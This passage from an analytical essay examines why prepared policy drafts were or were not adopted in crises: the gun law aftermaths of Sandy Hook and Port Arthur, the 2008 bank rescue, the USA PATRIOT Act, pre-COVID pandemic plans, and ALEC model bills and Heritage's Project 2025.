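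The attack in the American case was at least as shocking. On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. President Obama announced a set of proposals within five weeks. On 17 April 2013 the Senate voted on extending background checks to sales at gun shows and online. The measure got 54 votes and needed 60. A ban on many semi-automatic "assault weapons" got 40.

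These proposals were, if anything, more ready to adopt than the Australian ones. Congress had banned assault weapons from 1994 to 2004, so tested legal text already existed. Licensed dealers had been running background checks for years through a federal system that already had staff and funding. About nine in ten Americans told pollsters they supported wider checks. The background check measure did about as well as any proposal could on feasibility, cost and public acceptability.

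The difference was who could block it and whether the shooting changed their position. Australian states control gun law, and at a meeting in December 1987 Tasmania and Queensland had refused to join a national scheme. Barrie Unsworth, then premier of New South Wales, said afterwards that it would take a massacre in Tasmania to get reform. After one happened there, Tasmania could hardly keep refusing. John Howard, the prime minister, had just won a large majority and had the main opposition party's support, and he threatened a referendum to take control of gun law from any state that refused.

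In the US Senate, 41 members were enough to stop the bill. Many of the senators who opposed it represented states where gun owners were well organised and more likely than supporters of background checks to vote on the issue. A senator from one of those states probably risked more by voting yes than by voting no, even after Sandy Hook. Herweg and colleagues' point about threats to re-election also applies here, but the threat to these senators came from acting.

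The 1938 and 1990 laws look more like the Australian case. By the time of each disaster, opponents and supporters had spent years bargaining, and most of them already accepted that there should be a law. They still disagreed over its terms, and the disaster made it harder to keep arguing. The dispute over guns in the United States was about whether the federal government should restrict them further at all. More drafting would not have settled that, because the opponents understood the proposals and didn't want them.

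This explanation is most useful before a disaster, when someone can list the people who could block a proposal and ask what a disaster would change for each of them. The list may also show which parts of the proposal to give up. In June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Congress passed a gun law that included extra checks on buyers under 21 but left out an assault weapons ban and universal background checks. Fifteen Republican senators voted for it.

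## Emergency laws built from earlier drafts: the 2008 bank rescue and the USA PATRIOT Act

The American bank rescue became law 18 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. The USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Officials had worked on both subjects beforehand. The Treasury had a memo of about ten pages listing options, while the Justice Department had a stock of requests for legal powers, several of which Congress had already rejected.

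### The April 2008 memo

When Henry Paulson became Treasury secretary in 2006, he told his staff to prepare for a financial shock. Swagel (2009), in *The Financial Crisis*, says they prepared only broad outlines, because the details would depend on the crisis. The work became urgent in March 2008, when the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed and the Federal Reserve financed its sale. Phillip Swagel, then assistant secretary for economic policy, and Neel Kashkari, an adviser to Paulson, wrote a memo on what to do if the whole banking system ran short of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. They wrote more than a dozen versions as they discussed it with Treasury colleagues and the Fed.

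The "Break the Glass" memo had four options:

1. Buy troubled mortgage assets from the banks.
2. Leave the assets with the banks and insure them against losses.
3. Buy shares in the banks, which would give them capital directly.
4. Refinance risky mortgages into government-guaranteed loans, so that fewer borrowers would default and the assets built on their loans would recover.

The size of the fund came from a rough calculation. One estimate at the time put American institutions' losses on mortgage securities at $250 billion. The memo outlined a fund of $500 billion. According to the memo, some mix of asset purchases, capital injections and private fundraising would roughly offset the losses. It also called for the Treasury to take over the response from the Fed. The Fed could lend to a bank that was short of cash, but the memo described the banks' real problem as too little capital.

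Paulson preferred the first option because he disliked government ownership of banks on principle and feared that banks the government had bought into would struggle to become profitable and private again. In the version that Jester and colleagues describe, private firms would manage the assets, and taxpayers would bear the risk and keep any return.

All four options needed an act of Congress, and the Treasury decided not to ask for one. The economy was still growing that spring. Swagel thought Congress would agree only if Paulson and the Fed chairman, Ben Bernanke, declared that the financial system was about to collapse, and by then it might be too late. Jester and colleagues write that a refusal could have set off the collapse the Treasury was trying to prevent. Kingdon's advice to spend years getting people used to a proposal is hard to follow when publicizing the proposal could cause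 the emergency.

### The three-page bill of September

The April memo was an internal list of options, one of which the Treasury later drafted as the bill it sent to Congress in September. Later accounts tend to conflate the two documents, although the memo contained no legal text. Bank Director says the memo formed the "bones" of the rescue programme. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor who commented on Swagel's paper, criticised the Treasury for producing only three pages of draft legislation in the six months after Bear Stearns.

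After Lehman failed on 15 September, investors pulled money out of funds that lent to large companies, and some of those companies told the Treasury they might soon run out of cash. Paulson and Bernanke went to congressional leaders on 18 September, and two days later the Treasury sent them the text of its proposed rescue bill.

The U.S. Treasury's *Legislative Proposal for Treasury Authority to Purchase Mortgage-Related Assets* (2008) still had a blank for the Act's name. It allowed the secretary to hold up to $700 billion of mortgage-related assets at any one time, bought on whatever terms he chose, and to hire contractors without following the usual laws on public contracts. The power to buy would last two years. He had to consider financial stability and the taxpayer, and to report to Congress within three months of first using the power and twice a year after that. Section 8 barred courts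 and agencies from reviewing his decisions.

The Los Angeles Times, in *Bailout tab*, reported that such sweeping powers had virtually no precedent in American history. David Romer, an economist who discussed Swagel's paper, asked why the bill was so minimal if the Treasury had been working on the plan since March. Much of the answer is that the memo had, in Kashkari's later words, quoted by Bank Director, "No details, just concepts." The Treasury also wanted as much flexibility as possible. Swagel says it intended the text as a starting point for negotiation, but he concedes that sending something so sparse was a communication mistake.

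Congress reacted by adding supervision. The negotiated bill created a special inspector general and a congressional oversight panel, gave the government's auditors a role, and released the money in stages. It also set modest limits on executive pay. It did little to limit the secretary's discretion. The Heritage Foundation argued in *An Initial Review of the Bailout Agreement* that this discretion raised constitutional problems.

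On 29 September the House rejected this version by 228 votes to 205, and the S&P 500 share index fell 8.8 per cent that day. The Senate passed an amended bill on 1 October. The House accepted it on 3 October, by 263 to 171, and President Bush signed it at once.

Unlike the three-page bill, the final law let the Treasury go beyond mortgage assets and buy any other financial instrument if the secretary, after consulting the Fed chairman, decided that the purchase was necessary for financial stability.

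### From buying mortgages to buying bank shares

The Treasury used that clause almost immediately. On 14 October it announced that it would put up to $250 billion into banks by buying preferred shares, which pay a set dividend and usually carry no vote. Buying shares in banks was the memo's third option, and Paulson had not wanted it.

Buying the mortgage assets had turned out to be slow. Banks held more than 20,000 mortgage securities, each backed by its own pool of loans, and the Treasury expected to run only small test auctions by December. Swagel thought purchases might then have reached $5 billion or $10 billion a month, so the programme could have taken two years or more. Jester and colleagues also estimated that a dollar of new capital could support between $8 and $12 of lending, while a dollar spent on assets bought only a dollar of assets.

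The capital scheme was barely more advanced. Earlier work had assumed that the government would match money from private investors, but by October there were hardly any private investors to match. Treasury staff, bank regulators and outside lawyers wrote new terms between 9 and 13 October. The law gave the Treasury no power to force capital on a healthy bank, so they made the offer attractive, with a dividend of 5 per cent for five years and 9 per cent after that. The economist Alan Blinder objected that Paulson in practice forced some banks to take the money.

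Swagel says that Paulson sincerely meant to buy assets when he asked Congress for the money, and that a request to buy into banks would have won no Republican votes in the House. But Jester and colleagues report that, between the two House votes, they and Bernanke told Paulson that capital injections would probably be needed, and that he agreed and told the president so. The Treasury therefore already expected to change the plan when the House approved it on 3 October. The broad clause made the change legal, but the change was unpopular, and a month later the Treasury doubted that Congress would release the second half of the money.

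The memo helped in some ways. The capital option was already on the list when the Treasury needed it, and people who had argued over the alternatives for months still worked there. They also knew which actions needed new legal authority. Swagel suggests that academics who propose to "force" banks to do something should cite, in the next sentence, the law that allows it.

The plan lacked most of the later stages of readiness, including legal text, auction rules, share terms and any explanation for the public. Zingales compared it to a hurricane emergency plan that takes two months to start working, which seems fair for the asset purchases. The auctions were almost ready by late October, but Paulson then cancelled them to save the money for other uses.

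The idea of recapitalising banks would probably have reached the Treasury without the memo. Sweden had put public money into banks as part of its response to a banking crisis in the early 1990s, American economists were publicly urging the same thing, and Britain announced its own scheme on 8 October. The memo may have saved several days, which mattered a great deal that month, but it is hard to credit it with the decision to recapitalise. The clause that allowed the switch to buying bank shares came out of the September negotiations. Swagel argues that even the three-page bill would have covered bank shares, since it allowed purchases of instruments "related to" mortgages. A judge might have found that reading strained, but section 8 would have barred courts from reviewing it.

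### A mortgage plan kept inside the Treasury

The Treasury's work on mortgages is a better example of a prepared proposal that a government later adopted. In October 2007 two of its economists, Ted Gayer and John Worth, designed a subsidy for lenders who cut interest rates for borrowers at risk of losing their homes. The lender would pay for the first half of a percentage point, and the government would pay half the cost of further cuts, up to a total cut of 4.5 points. The subsidy would end after five years, or earlier if the borrower defaulted.

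Treasury analysis suggested that several million households could avoid foreclosure this way, but hardly anyone in power wanted it. The Fed's housing staff were more concerned with people who owed more than their homes were worth, and many in the White House refused to spend public money on borrowers they considered irresponsible. Members of Congress called for more help for homeowners but, in Swagel's view, did not want to vote for the spending.

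In March 2009 the Obama administration adopted what Swagel calls a refinement of this proposal. Lenders first cut a borrower's monthly payment to 38 per cent of income, and the government then shared the cost of bringing it down to 31 per cent. The economics of the proposal had not changed much in 17 months, but there was a new president and a far deeper recession, and Congress had already voted for a large fund. The programme's sponsors expected to help three to four million households, but fewer than two million received permanent changes to their loans.

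Before that, a rival proposal got most of the attention. Late in 2008 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, proposed that the government cover half of a lender's loss if a borrower defaulted after the lender had eased the terms of the loan. Treasury economists thought the incentives were backwards, because the government would pay the lender nothing if the borrower stayed in the home and a large sum if the borrower lost it. The FDIC's defence was that falling house prices gave lenders a reason to foreclose quickly, which the insurance would offset.

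Consumer groups, the bankers' association and Elizabeth Warren, who chaired the panel overseeing the rescue, all endorsed the FDIC plan. Swagel says Warren conceded to Treasury staff that it would benefit banks more than homeowners. He infers that she backed it because something had to be done and it seemed to be the only plan proposed. This is one side's account of a private conversation, and Swagel's department was competing with the FDIC. Still, Warren could hardly have endorsed the Treasury's subsidy plan while the administration was unwilling to propose it, so that plan was not "lying around" in Friedman's sense, at least for anyone outside the Treasury.

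### What the Justice Department had already asked for

The drafts behind the USA PATRIOT Act had a more public history. In February 1995 the Clinton administration sent Congress a counterterrorism bill, which Senator Joe Biden introduced. Two months later a bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. Congress still took a year to pass a law, and it left out several of the wiretap powers the administration wanted because civil libertarians and conservatives who distrusted federal police had together opposed them. The law did include strict limits on prisoners' appeals to federal courts, which Republicans had sought for years and which had little to do with preventing bombings.

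The Justice Department and its allies in Congress kept trying. Many of the Act's main powers had been proposed before 2001, though Biden exaggerated when he said that year that the bill the administration sent to Congress was essentially his own from 1995.

| Power in the 2001 Act | What came before it | Did it have an expiry date? |
|---|---|---|
| Roving wiretaps in intelligence cases, which follow a person from phone to phone | Criminal investigators had them from 1986. Congress refused to loosen the rules in 1996, then did so in 1998 | Yes |
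| Searches that agents disclose to the target only afterwards | A 1999 bill on methamphetamine had a similar clause. Congress dropped it and passed the rest in 2000 | No |
| Orders to record who contacts whom online, without the content | The Clinton administration asked for clear rules in 2000. A House committee preferred a stricter standard, and no bill passed | No |
| Orders for business records in intelligence cases | A 1998 law covered only transport companies, hotels, storage firms and vehicle rental | Yes |
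| Tighter checks by banks on foreign accounts | A House committee approved a bill in 2000, and Senator Carl Levin introduced another in August 2001 | No |
| Intelligence wiretaps where foreign intelligence is only "a significant purpose" | Officials had long argued over how far intelligence and criminal investigators could work together, but the change in the law was new | Yes |
| Detention of non-citizens suspected of terrorism for up to seven days without charge | Mostly new | No |

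The PATRIOT Act's rule on internet records mostly confirmed what judges were already allowing under a 1986 law written for telephones. The rule on business records went much further than the 1998 version, since it covered "any tangible things" and required less evidence. Members of Congress had proposed the banking rules earlier, but banks and their allies in the Senate had blocked them.

### Forty-five days

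The Senate acted first, attaching wider wiretap and internet-tracking powers to a spending bill by voice vote on 13 September 2001, two days after the attacks. Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, complained that senators had not had time to read the provisions.

The Justice Department circulated its own draft on 19 September, and John Ashcroft, the attorney general, wanted Congress to pass it within days, but the House Judiciary Committee took two weeks. On 3 October the committee approved, by 36 votes to 0, a narrower version in which the main surveillance powers would expire after two years. On 11 October the Senate passed, by 96 to 1, a bill that was closer to the administration's request and had no expiry dates. The next day House leaders replaced the committee's bill with a text close to the Senate's. The House passed it by 337 to 79, before most members could have read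 it properly.

A letter containing anthrax reached the Senate majority leader's office on 15 October, and congressional offices closed while the two chambers settled the final text. The House passed the bill on 24 October by 357 to 66. The Senate followed the next day by 98 to 1, with Russ Feingold of Wisconsin voting against, and President Bush signed it on 26 October.

Congress changed the department's draft. Ashcroft had asked for power to hold non-citizens indefinitely without charge if he certified them as a threat, but Congress limited such detention to seven days. It also refused to let prosecutors use recordings from foreign governments that American agents could not lawfully have made.

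Opponents' main gain was the sunset clause, under which 16 of the surveillance provisions would expire at the end of 2005 unless Congress renewed them. Dick Armey, the Republican House majority leader, was among those who insisted on it. In 2006 Congress made 14 of the 16 permanent, so for most of the powers the clause led to little more than a debate.

Expiry dates had more effect on the other two powers, roving wiretaps and business records, which Congress renewed only temporarily. In June 2013 newspapers revealed that the National Security Agency was using the business records power to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. James Sensenbrenner, who had introduced the Act in the House, said Congress had never intended this. The power was due to expire on 1 June 2015, so Congress had to vote on it. A law passed on 2 June banned the bulk collection after a 180-day transition,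 and the programme ended that November. Both powers lapsed in March 2020, when Congress failed to agree on another renewal.

### Did the drafts fit the crisis?

The commission that investigated the attacks reported in 2004 that government agencies had failed to share and act on information they already had. In August 2001, for instance, the FBI was looking for two of the future hijackers. An official misread the rules separating intelligence work from criminal cases and kept criminal investigators out of the search for one of them. Defenders of the Act rightly point out that its "significant purpose" rule and information-sharing clauses addressed that problem.

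The clause on delayed-notice searches fit the emergency much less well. It had come from a drug bill, applied to any federal crime and had no expiry date. In the year to September 2010, officials made 3,970 requests for these searches or for extensions of them, including 3,034 in drug cases and 37 in terrorism cases. The airport security bill dealt directly with how the hijackers got weapons onto the planes, but it did not become law until 19 November 2001, partly because Congress was arguing over whether airport screeners should be federal employees.

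Supporters of the Act had a reasonable answer to the charge that the Justice Department had simply pulled out an old wish list. Biden argued that it made no sense to let investigators use a tool against the Mafia but not against terrorists. Congress had also refused some of these powers when terrorism inside the United States seemed a smaller danger, and nearly 3,000 deaths were a good reason to reconsider. This argument is strong for roving wiretaps but weak for secret searches in drug cases, because the attacks did not change the need for them. The department defended these searches by saying that some appeals courts already allowed them and the Act only set a uniform rule, but Congress could have considered that rule in an ordinary bill, with the usual time for debate.

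The bank rescue is a weaker example of officials using a crisis to get what they already wanted. Jester and colleagues call buying stakes in banks "anathema" to their own policy views, but they did it anyway. Paulson's preference did shape the September bill, which would have funded asset purchases even though the April memo had been written for a shortage of capital. The Treasury argues that no other request could have passed. Zingales replied that Treasury officials were treating a proper democratic check as an obstacle, and that the House was right to reject what he called a blank cheque. Someone can accept the Treasury's reading of the votes and still think section 8 was indefensible, because buying mortgages didn't require immunity from the courts.

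In both cases the people with usable drafts worked in government. Outsiders had some influence when they argued for something already on the officials' list, as the economists who favoured capital injections did. Outsiders who started from nothing found it harder. On 20 September 2001 a coalition of more than 150 organisations published ten principles for protecting civil liberties after the attacks. The Justice Department had circulated its legal text the day before, and a list of principles gave a sympathetic legislator little to offer as an amendment. A group that expects to defend existing protections in the next emergency could at least draft its safeguards in advance, starting with an expiry date and a right of appeal to a court.

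## Why pandemic plans written before COVID-19 went largely unused

By the end of 2019 the American and British governments had both written plans for a pandemic and rehearsed for one with hundreds of officials, which was much more than the US Treasury had done before the banking crisis of 2008. But when COVID-19 arrived, the White House did not follow its playbook, and British ministers soon abandoned their strategy. Medical researchers had also prepared for a new epidemic, and they began using much of that work within weeks.

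### The American playbook and Crimson Contagion

Governments responded poorly at first to the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic, and American officials wanted to do better next time. Diamond and Toosi (2020) report in *Trump team failed to follow NSC's pandemic playbook* that career civil servants and political appointees spent 2016 writing a guide for the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy.

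The National Security Council's *Playbook for Early Response to High-Consequence Emerging Infectious Disease Threats* (2016) divides an outbreak into phases. One human case of a dangerous pathogen anywhere in the world is an "elevated threat", and several confirmed cases are a "credible threat". For each phase, the playbook lists questions, the agencies that should answer them, and decisions that may have to go to senior officials. At the credible-threat phase, for example, officials should consider declaring a public health emergency, restricting travel and finding money for the response. The list of worrying pathogens includes new coronaviruses. The questions in an appendix include whether health workers have enough protective equipment and, if not, whether to release some from the federal stockpile.

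Axios' *Road not taken* (2020) reported in late March that officials following the playbook would have started gathering masks and gloves at least two months earlier. Trump administration officials replied that the advice was dated, according to KFF Health News' *NSC's Pandemic Handbook Listed Out Step-By-Step Instructions For The White House* (2020). The health secretary declared a public health emergency on 31 January. Officials also had other plans, and by 13 March they had adapted an existing influenza plan into a COVID-19 response plan.

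Following the playbook would probably have helped, but less than the news coverage implied. The playbook says its section on outbreaks abroad is not "a comprehensive concept of operations", and most of the document consists of questions. Officials could have asked them all on time and still given bad answers. The playbook also could not have made up for the shortage of masks. In early March 2020 the health department said its stockpile held about 1 per cent of the masks the country would need in a full-blown pandemic. The government had handed out tens of millions of respirators during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had not replaced most of them.

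The Department of Health and Human Services also ran a series of exercises in 2019 called Crimson Contagion. The City of Chicago (2019) lists four events, starting with a discussion among the department's staff in January and ending with a four-day exercise in August. More than a dozen federal agencies took part, along with several states and hospitals. In the scenario, an H7N9 influenza strain had begun to spread easily between people, tourists carried it out of China, and 110 million Americans were expected to fall ill.

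Participants in the 2019 Crimson Contagion exercise could not agree which federal agency was in charge, and they found that the country could not make enough protective equipment. HuffPost, relaying the *New York Times*, reported that the administration did little about these lessons. This is a little unfair, since the Department of Health and Human Services' *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) dates from October, and the three months or so before the first American COVID-19 case were too short to build a mask industry. But officials could have settled who was in charge in that time, and the government was still moving the lead role from the health department to the emergency management agency, FEMA, in the second half of March 2020.

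### The British strategy and Exercise Cygnus

Britain's only national pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was written for influenza. It assumed that half the population might fall ill, that 2.5 per cent of those people might die, and that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading. Hallett (2024), who chairs the public inquiry into the pandemic, calculates in *Module 1 report* that this would have meant up to 837,500 deaths at Britain's 2020 population. Officials who followed the strategy would have managed deaths more than prevented them. They would have encouraged healthy people to carry on with their normal lives and relied on them to follow government advice voluntarily.

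More than 950 people from government departments, health services, prisons and local bodies took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal in October 2016 of the seventh week of a severe influenza pandemic. The exercise report concluded that Britain's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

The government responded in March 2017 by setting up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board. Its work plan covered hospital triage, social care, the handling of large numbers of bodies, and a draft emergency bill. A ministerial committee had also asked for work on "more radical measures" to control transmission and on whether to keep non-essential workers at home, but officials left both out of the plan. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. Its next meeting was on 23 January 2020, the day China locked down Wuhan.

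Ministers dropped the 2011 strategy when the pandemic reached Britain. Matt Hancock, who had been responsible for the strategy as health secretary since July 2018, later called it "woefully inadequate". On 23 March 2020 the government ordered people to stay at home. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist, told the inquiry that lockdown was an "ad hoc public health intervention contrived in real time".

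The draft bill was the main exception. Officials turned it into the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed in less than a week that March. The act let retired doctors and nurses return to work quickly and simplified the registration of deaths. Both measures suited a strategy of coping with a pandemic. Ministers ordered the lockdown in England under a different law, from 1984.

### Why officials did not use the plans

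Hallett's best-known finding is that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Planning in the United States also favored influenza. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2022) describes several federal influenza plans and notes that the government had no public plan for developing drugs and vaccines against a new pathogen.

Planning for the wrong disease can't fully explain why the plans went unused. The American playbook named coronaviruses, and the White House still did not follow it. Exercise Cygnus had shown that Britain wasn't ready even for a severe influenza pandemic. Hancock told the inquiry that the bigger mistake was assuming that nobody could stop the virus. He had an obvious interest in blaming a document he inherited, but Hallett largely agrees with him about the assumption.

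British officials had also rehearsed for a coronavirus. In February 2016, in Exercise Alice, they worked through an outbreak of MERS, a deadly coronavirus disease, with 50 confirmed cases and about 650 possible contacts. They discussed South Korea's 2015 MERS outbreak, when the authorities quarantined about 17,000 people, and listed 12 actions to take. These included a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation. Nobody assigned the actions to anyone, and officials never finished the briefing paper or the comparison. Local government representatives did not learn of the exercise until 2022.

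Britain also had nobody responsible for a dangerous new disease that spread widely. One programme dealt with small outbreaks of very dangerous diseases, and another dealt with pandemic influenza. The first already used testing, contact tracing and isolation, but because nobody was responsible for larger outbreaks of such diseases, nobody worked out how to expand these methods beyond a few hundred cases. That programme had commissioned four new treatment centres for airborne diseases, with eight beds in total.

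Staff shortages made this worse. In August 2017 the official in charge of civil emergencies warned that the health department had not committed enough people to the readiness board's work. The board later stopped meeting, largely because many officials had moved to planning for Britain to leave the European Union without an agreement. In the United States, outgoing officials took Donald Trump's aides through an influenza scenario seven days before he took office in January 2017, according to the Center for Presidential Transition's *Before Trump's inauguration, a warning* (2020). Many of those aides had left government by 2020. The White House also disbanded the National Security Council's pandemic office in 2018, according to The Week's *The White House ignored a literal 'pandemic playbook'*.

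It is less clear how much closing that office mattered. Outside the Beltway's *NSC Sounded Coronavirus Alarm But Was Ignored* quotes a *Washington Post* column reporting that the council's remaining staff urged the White House to act very early. If so, the more serious problem was that their superiors did not act on the warning.

Leaders also believed they were better prepared than they were. Hancock knew about Cygnus and the readiness board, and said the board's existence reassured him. When ministers discussed Cygnus in February 2017, the meeting record did not mention the exercise's main conclusion. The inquiry's second report blames "misleading assurances" from the health department for part of the slow response, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). A plan can therefore do some harm if ministers take it as evidence that somebody has dealt with the problem.

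Political reluctance is the hardest cause to measure. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) describes the response of Britain's four governments as often "too little, too late". But British ministers had no lockdown plan to carry out, and the Treasury had never studied what a lockdown would cost, so it was reasonable to hesitate before closing most of the economy, even if it turned out badly. The American playbook did have conditions for moving from one phase to the next, and the outbreak met the early ones in January. Those conditions only required officials to ask questions and consider options, so a president who wanted to play down the threat could do so without breaking any rule.

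Unfinished work and the lack of an owner probably mattered most, because both would have caused trouble in any severe pandemic, under any minister.

### Did better-prepared countries do better?

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security think tank, and the Johns Hopkins center published the first Global Health Security Index, with research by the Economist Intelligence Unit.

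## Model bills, commission drafts and presidential transition playbooks

Unlike the officials who wrote the pandemic plans for their own departments, interest groups, think tanks and commissions have to persuade someone else to use what they write. Many therefore prepare the exact document a decision-maker needs, such as a bill for a legislator to introduce, an order for a president to sign, or a clause that fits into a law Congress passes every year.

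### How a model bill reaches a state legislature

Many American state legislators have few staff and hold other jobs, because their legislature meets for only part of the year. To prepare a bill from scratch, they have to research the subject, find the existing laws it would change, settle the wording with lawyers and find witnesses. A model bill is draft legislation that an outside group writes for legislators to introduce with few changes. The group often does much of the other work too.

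The best-known supplier is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC). Conservative activists founded it in 1973 because they thought the states were spending and regulating too much, as Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, a political scientist, explains in the University of Texas at Austin's *State Capture with Alexander Hertel-Fernandez*. In 2019 USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, published a two-year investigation of model bills from ALEC and many other groups. A typical bill goes through five steps:

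1. **Drafting.** At ALEC, company representatives and legislators write the text together in task forces, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposes the organisation.
2. **Finding a sponsor.** ALEC approaches legislators when they are first elected and meets them again at annual conferences. Other groups send a lobbyist. Joe Haveman, a Michigan senator who sponsored a bill protecting one company from asbestos claims, said, "Somebody targeted me, and I had to do it."
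3. **Fitting it to state law.** The sponsor gives the text to the legislature's own lawyers. In March 2017 the office of Wisconsin's Assembly speaker sent them a model bill on campus speech and asked for it to be "drafted as stated".
4. **Finding co-sponsors.** Members of the Pennsylvania House circulate a short memo that summarises a bill but leaves out its wording and its author.
5. **Introduction and hearings.** The group supplies experts. Mark Behrens, a lawyer who co-chairs an ALEC task force, testified in at least 13 states for its model bill on asbestos claims.

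A sponsor can complete all five steps without learning much about the subject. Jerry Sonnenberg, who introduced the asbestos bill in Colorado, relied on what he called "my experts" to explain it. He said he had not known that Behrens worked for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. Colorado legislators rejected the bill in 2017 and again in 2018.

### How often states copy model bills, and who copies them

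The reporters wrote a program that compared known model bills with nearly a million bills from Congress and all 50 states. LegiScan, a legislative tracking service, supplied the text, according to beSpacific. Over about eight years, legislators introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from models, and more than 2,100 became law. More than 4,000 of the 10,000 bills benefited industry.

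These figures understate the use of outside drafts, because the program could not detect a bill that took a model's idea and reworded it. About one in five of the copied bills became law, but the reporters gave no rate for ordinary bills, so the figures don't show that copying helps a bill pass. The total also counts a model each time someone introduces it. One model, which would require judges to disregard foreign law that conflicts with constitutional rights, accounts for 53 introductions. Matching text doesn't always come from an interest group, since states also copy each other, as New York did when it brought its AI safety law closer to California's.

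In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin used a method that could also catch reworded bills. They took nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from one business lobby and trained a classifier to recognise state bills that shared the proposals' wording or concepts. They estimated that legislators derived 10,370 bills from these proposals between 1995 and 2013, of which 1,573 became law. The two studies cover different groups and periods, so the similarity between their totals is a coincidence.

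Hertel-Fernandez also asked which legislators use model bills. His main study used leaked ALEC documents that showed which states enacted its bills in 1995 and which legislators sponsored them, as he explains in a post for LSE (2014). He concludes in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014) that legislators rely on these bills when they lack the time and resources to write their own, especially if they already sympathise with business. He told the reporters that inexperienced members use them most. Such members know they are conservative and pro-business, but don't yet know which bills follow from that.

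If he is right, a model bill lets a legislator who already agrees with its general aim act on it with little effort, but does little to change anyone's mind. Liberal groups have written model bills too, and Hertel-Fernandez thinks they have had less success because they did not build long relationships with legislators. Building those relationships is probably harder than publishing a good draft and waiting for someone to pick it up.

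A bill can also spread widely without doing much. The "Right to Try" bill lets terminally ill patients take experimental drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not fully approved. A consultant to a chain of cancer hospitals thought of the name, and focus groups liked it. The Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank in Arizona, set out to get the bill passed in enough states to put pressure on Congress. Forty-one states passed it, and President Trump signed a federal version in May 2018. The FDA already had a programme for such patients and approved more than 90 per cent of requests. Alison Bateman-House, a medical ethicist, had heard of only two people who got drugs through the new laws, though Goldwater also pointed to a Texas doctor's trial with 200 patients. The bill was cheap and popular, which are two of Kingdon's criteria for whether an idea survives, but neither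 shows that patients needed it.

### Heritage's plans for new presidents

A new American president fills about 4,000 political posts and can sign executive orders on the first day without congressional approval. A transition playbook is a set of policies, draft orders and staffing plans that a group prepares for an incoming government. The most famous examples come from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington.

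Heritage released the first *Mandate for Leadership* just after Ronald Reagan won the 1980 election. It had 20 volumes, 3,000 pages and more than 2,000 recommendations (White, 1981, *Reagan Given Passing Grade By Conservative Think tank*). Reagan had it on his desk by the end of his first week in office. David Stockman, his budget director, said it let the administration "hit the ground running" (Education Week, 1981).

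Project 2025 went further. Heritage and its allies published a new *Mandate* of about 900 pages in April 2023, 19 months before the next election. They also trained future officials, compiled lists of people to appoint and wrote a playbook for the first day, according to Salon's *Trump's failure hides Project 2025 success* (2026), a hostile opinion column. Unlike the policy book, the draft orders were not public. Russell Vought, Trump's former budget director and the author of one of the book's chapters, told undercover reporters in 2024 that his own think tank was drafting hundreds of orders, regulations and memos.

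The plan polled badly, and Trump disowned it. In July 2024 he called parts of it "seriously extreme". After he won, he made Vought budget director again, and on his first day back he signed 26 executive orders, compared with one on his first day in 2017. One of them restored Schedule F, as Project 2025 had recommended. This job category removes civil service protections from thousands of federal workers, making them easier to dismiss.

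Trump had signed the original version of that order in October 2020, and President Biden revoked it three months later, which weakens the case for crediting Heritage with it. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that former Trump officials founded, had also drafted its own set of orders. Preparation probably explains much of the difference between one order and 26, but it is hard to say whose preparation mattered.

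### How people count adopted proposals

The Heritage Foundation has claimed considerable success for its recommendations since 1981, but has defined success in different ways. Its figure for Reagan's first year was 49 per cent, according to The Washington Times (2018). Heritage's *REAGAN AND HERITAGE* says that his administration "adopted or attempted" nearly two-thirds. In 2018 Heritage claimed 64 per cent for Trump's first year, counting any recommendation that he had put in his budget, carried out through regulatory guidance or had "under consideration". The Washington Times then reported that he had "implemented" nearly two-thirds of them. A president's budget is only a request to Congress, so a recommendation could count as a success before any policy had changed.

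The latest count of Project 2025's progress by an organisation outside Heritage comes from the Center for Progressive Reform, which opposes the plan. Its *Tracking Project 2025 Update* (2025) reported that the share of actions begun or completed rose from 28 per cent in April 2025 to 47 per cent that October. Its *Project 2025 Executive Action Tracker* (2026) put the share at 53 per cent by February 2026. Heritage gave the same percentage in a June fundraising email and did not respond to questions about it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Over Half of Project 2025 Now in Place, Heritage Foundation Says* (2026). The Project 2025 Tracker, a volunteer count started by two Reddit users, is more recent.

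| Count of Project 2025 | Date | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Progressive Reform | February 2026 | Domestic actions the executive branch had begun or completed | 283 of 532 (53%) |
| Heritage, in Bloomberg Law | June 2026 | Proposals "implemented" | 53% |
| Project 2025 Tracker | August 2026 | Objectives completed | 141 of 321 (44%) |
| Project 2025 Tracker | August 2026 | Objectives in progress | 70 of 321 (22%) |

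The counts depend on how people split a 900-page book into separate proposals, which is why one list has 532 items and another 321. They also depend on what people count as "completed". The volunteers marked the repeal of the Corporate Transparency Act, a law on disclosing who owns companies, as complete when the Treasury stopped collecting the data, although only Congress can repeal an act. They also marked the weakening of federal unions as complete while the order was still in court. Baio, in *Trump is nearly halfway through Project 2025 agenda*, reported in August 2025 that 115 of 317 objectives had become reality, "about 46 percent", but 115 is 36 per cent of 317. The higher figure may include partial credit for work in progress.

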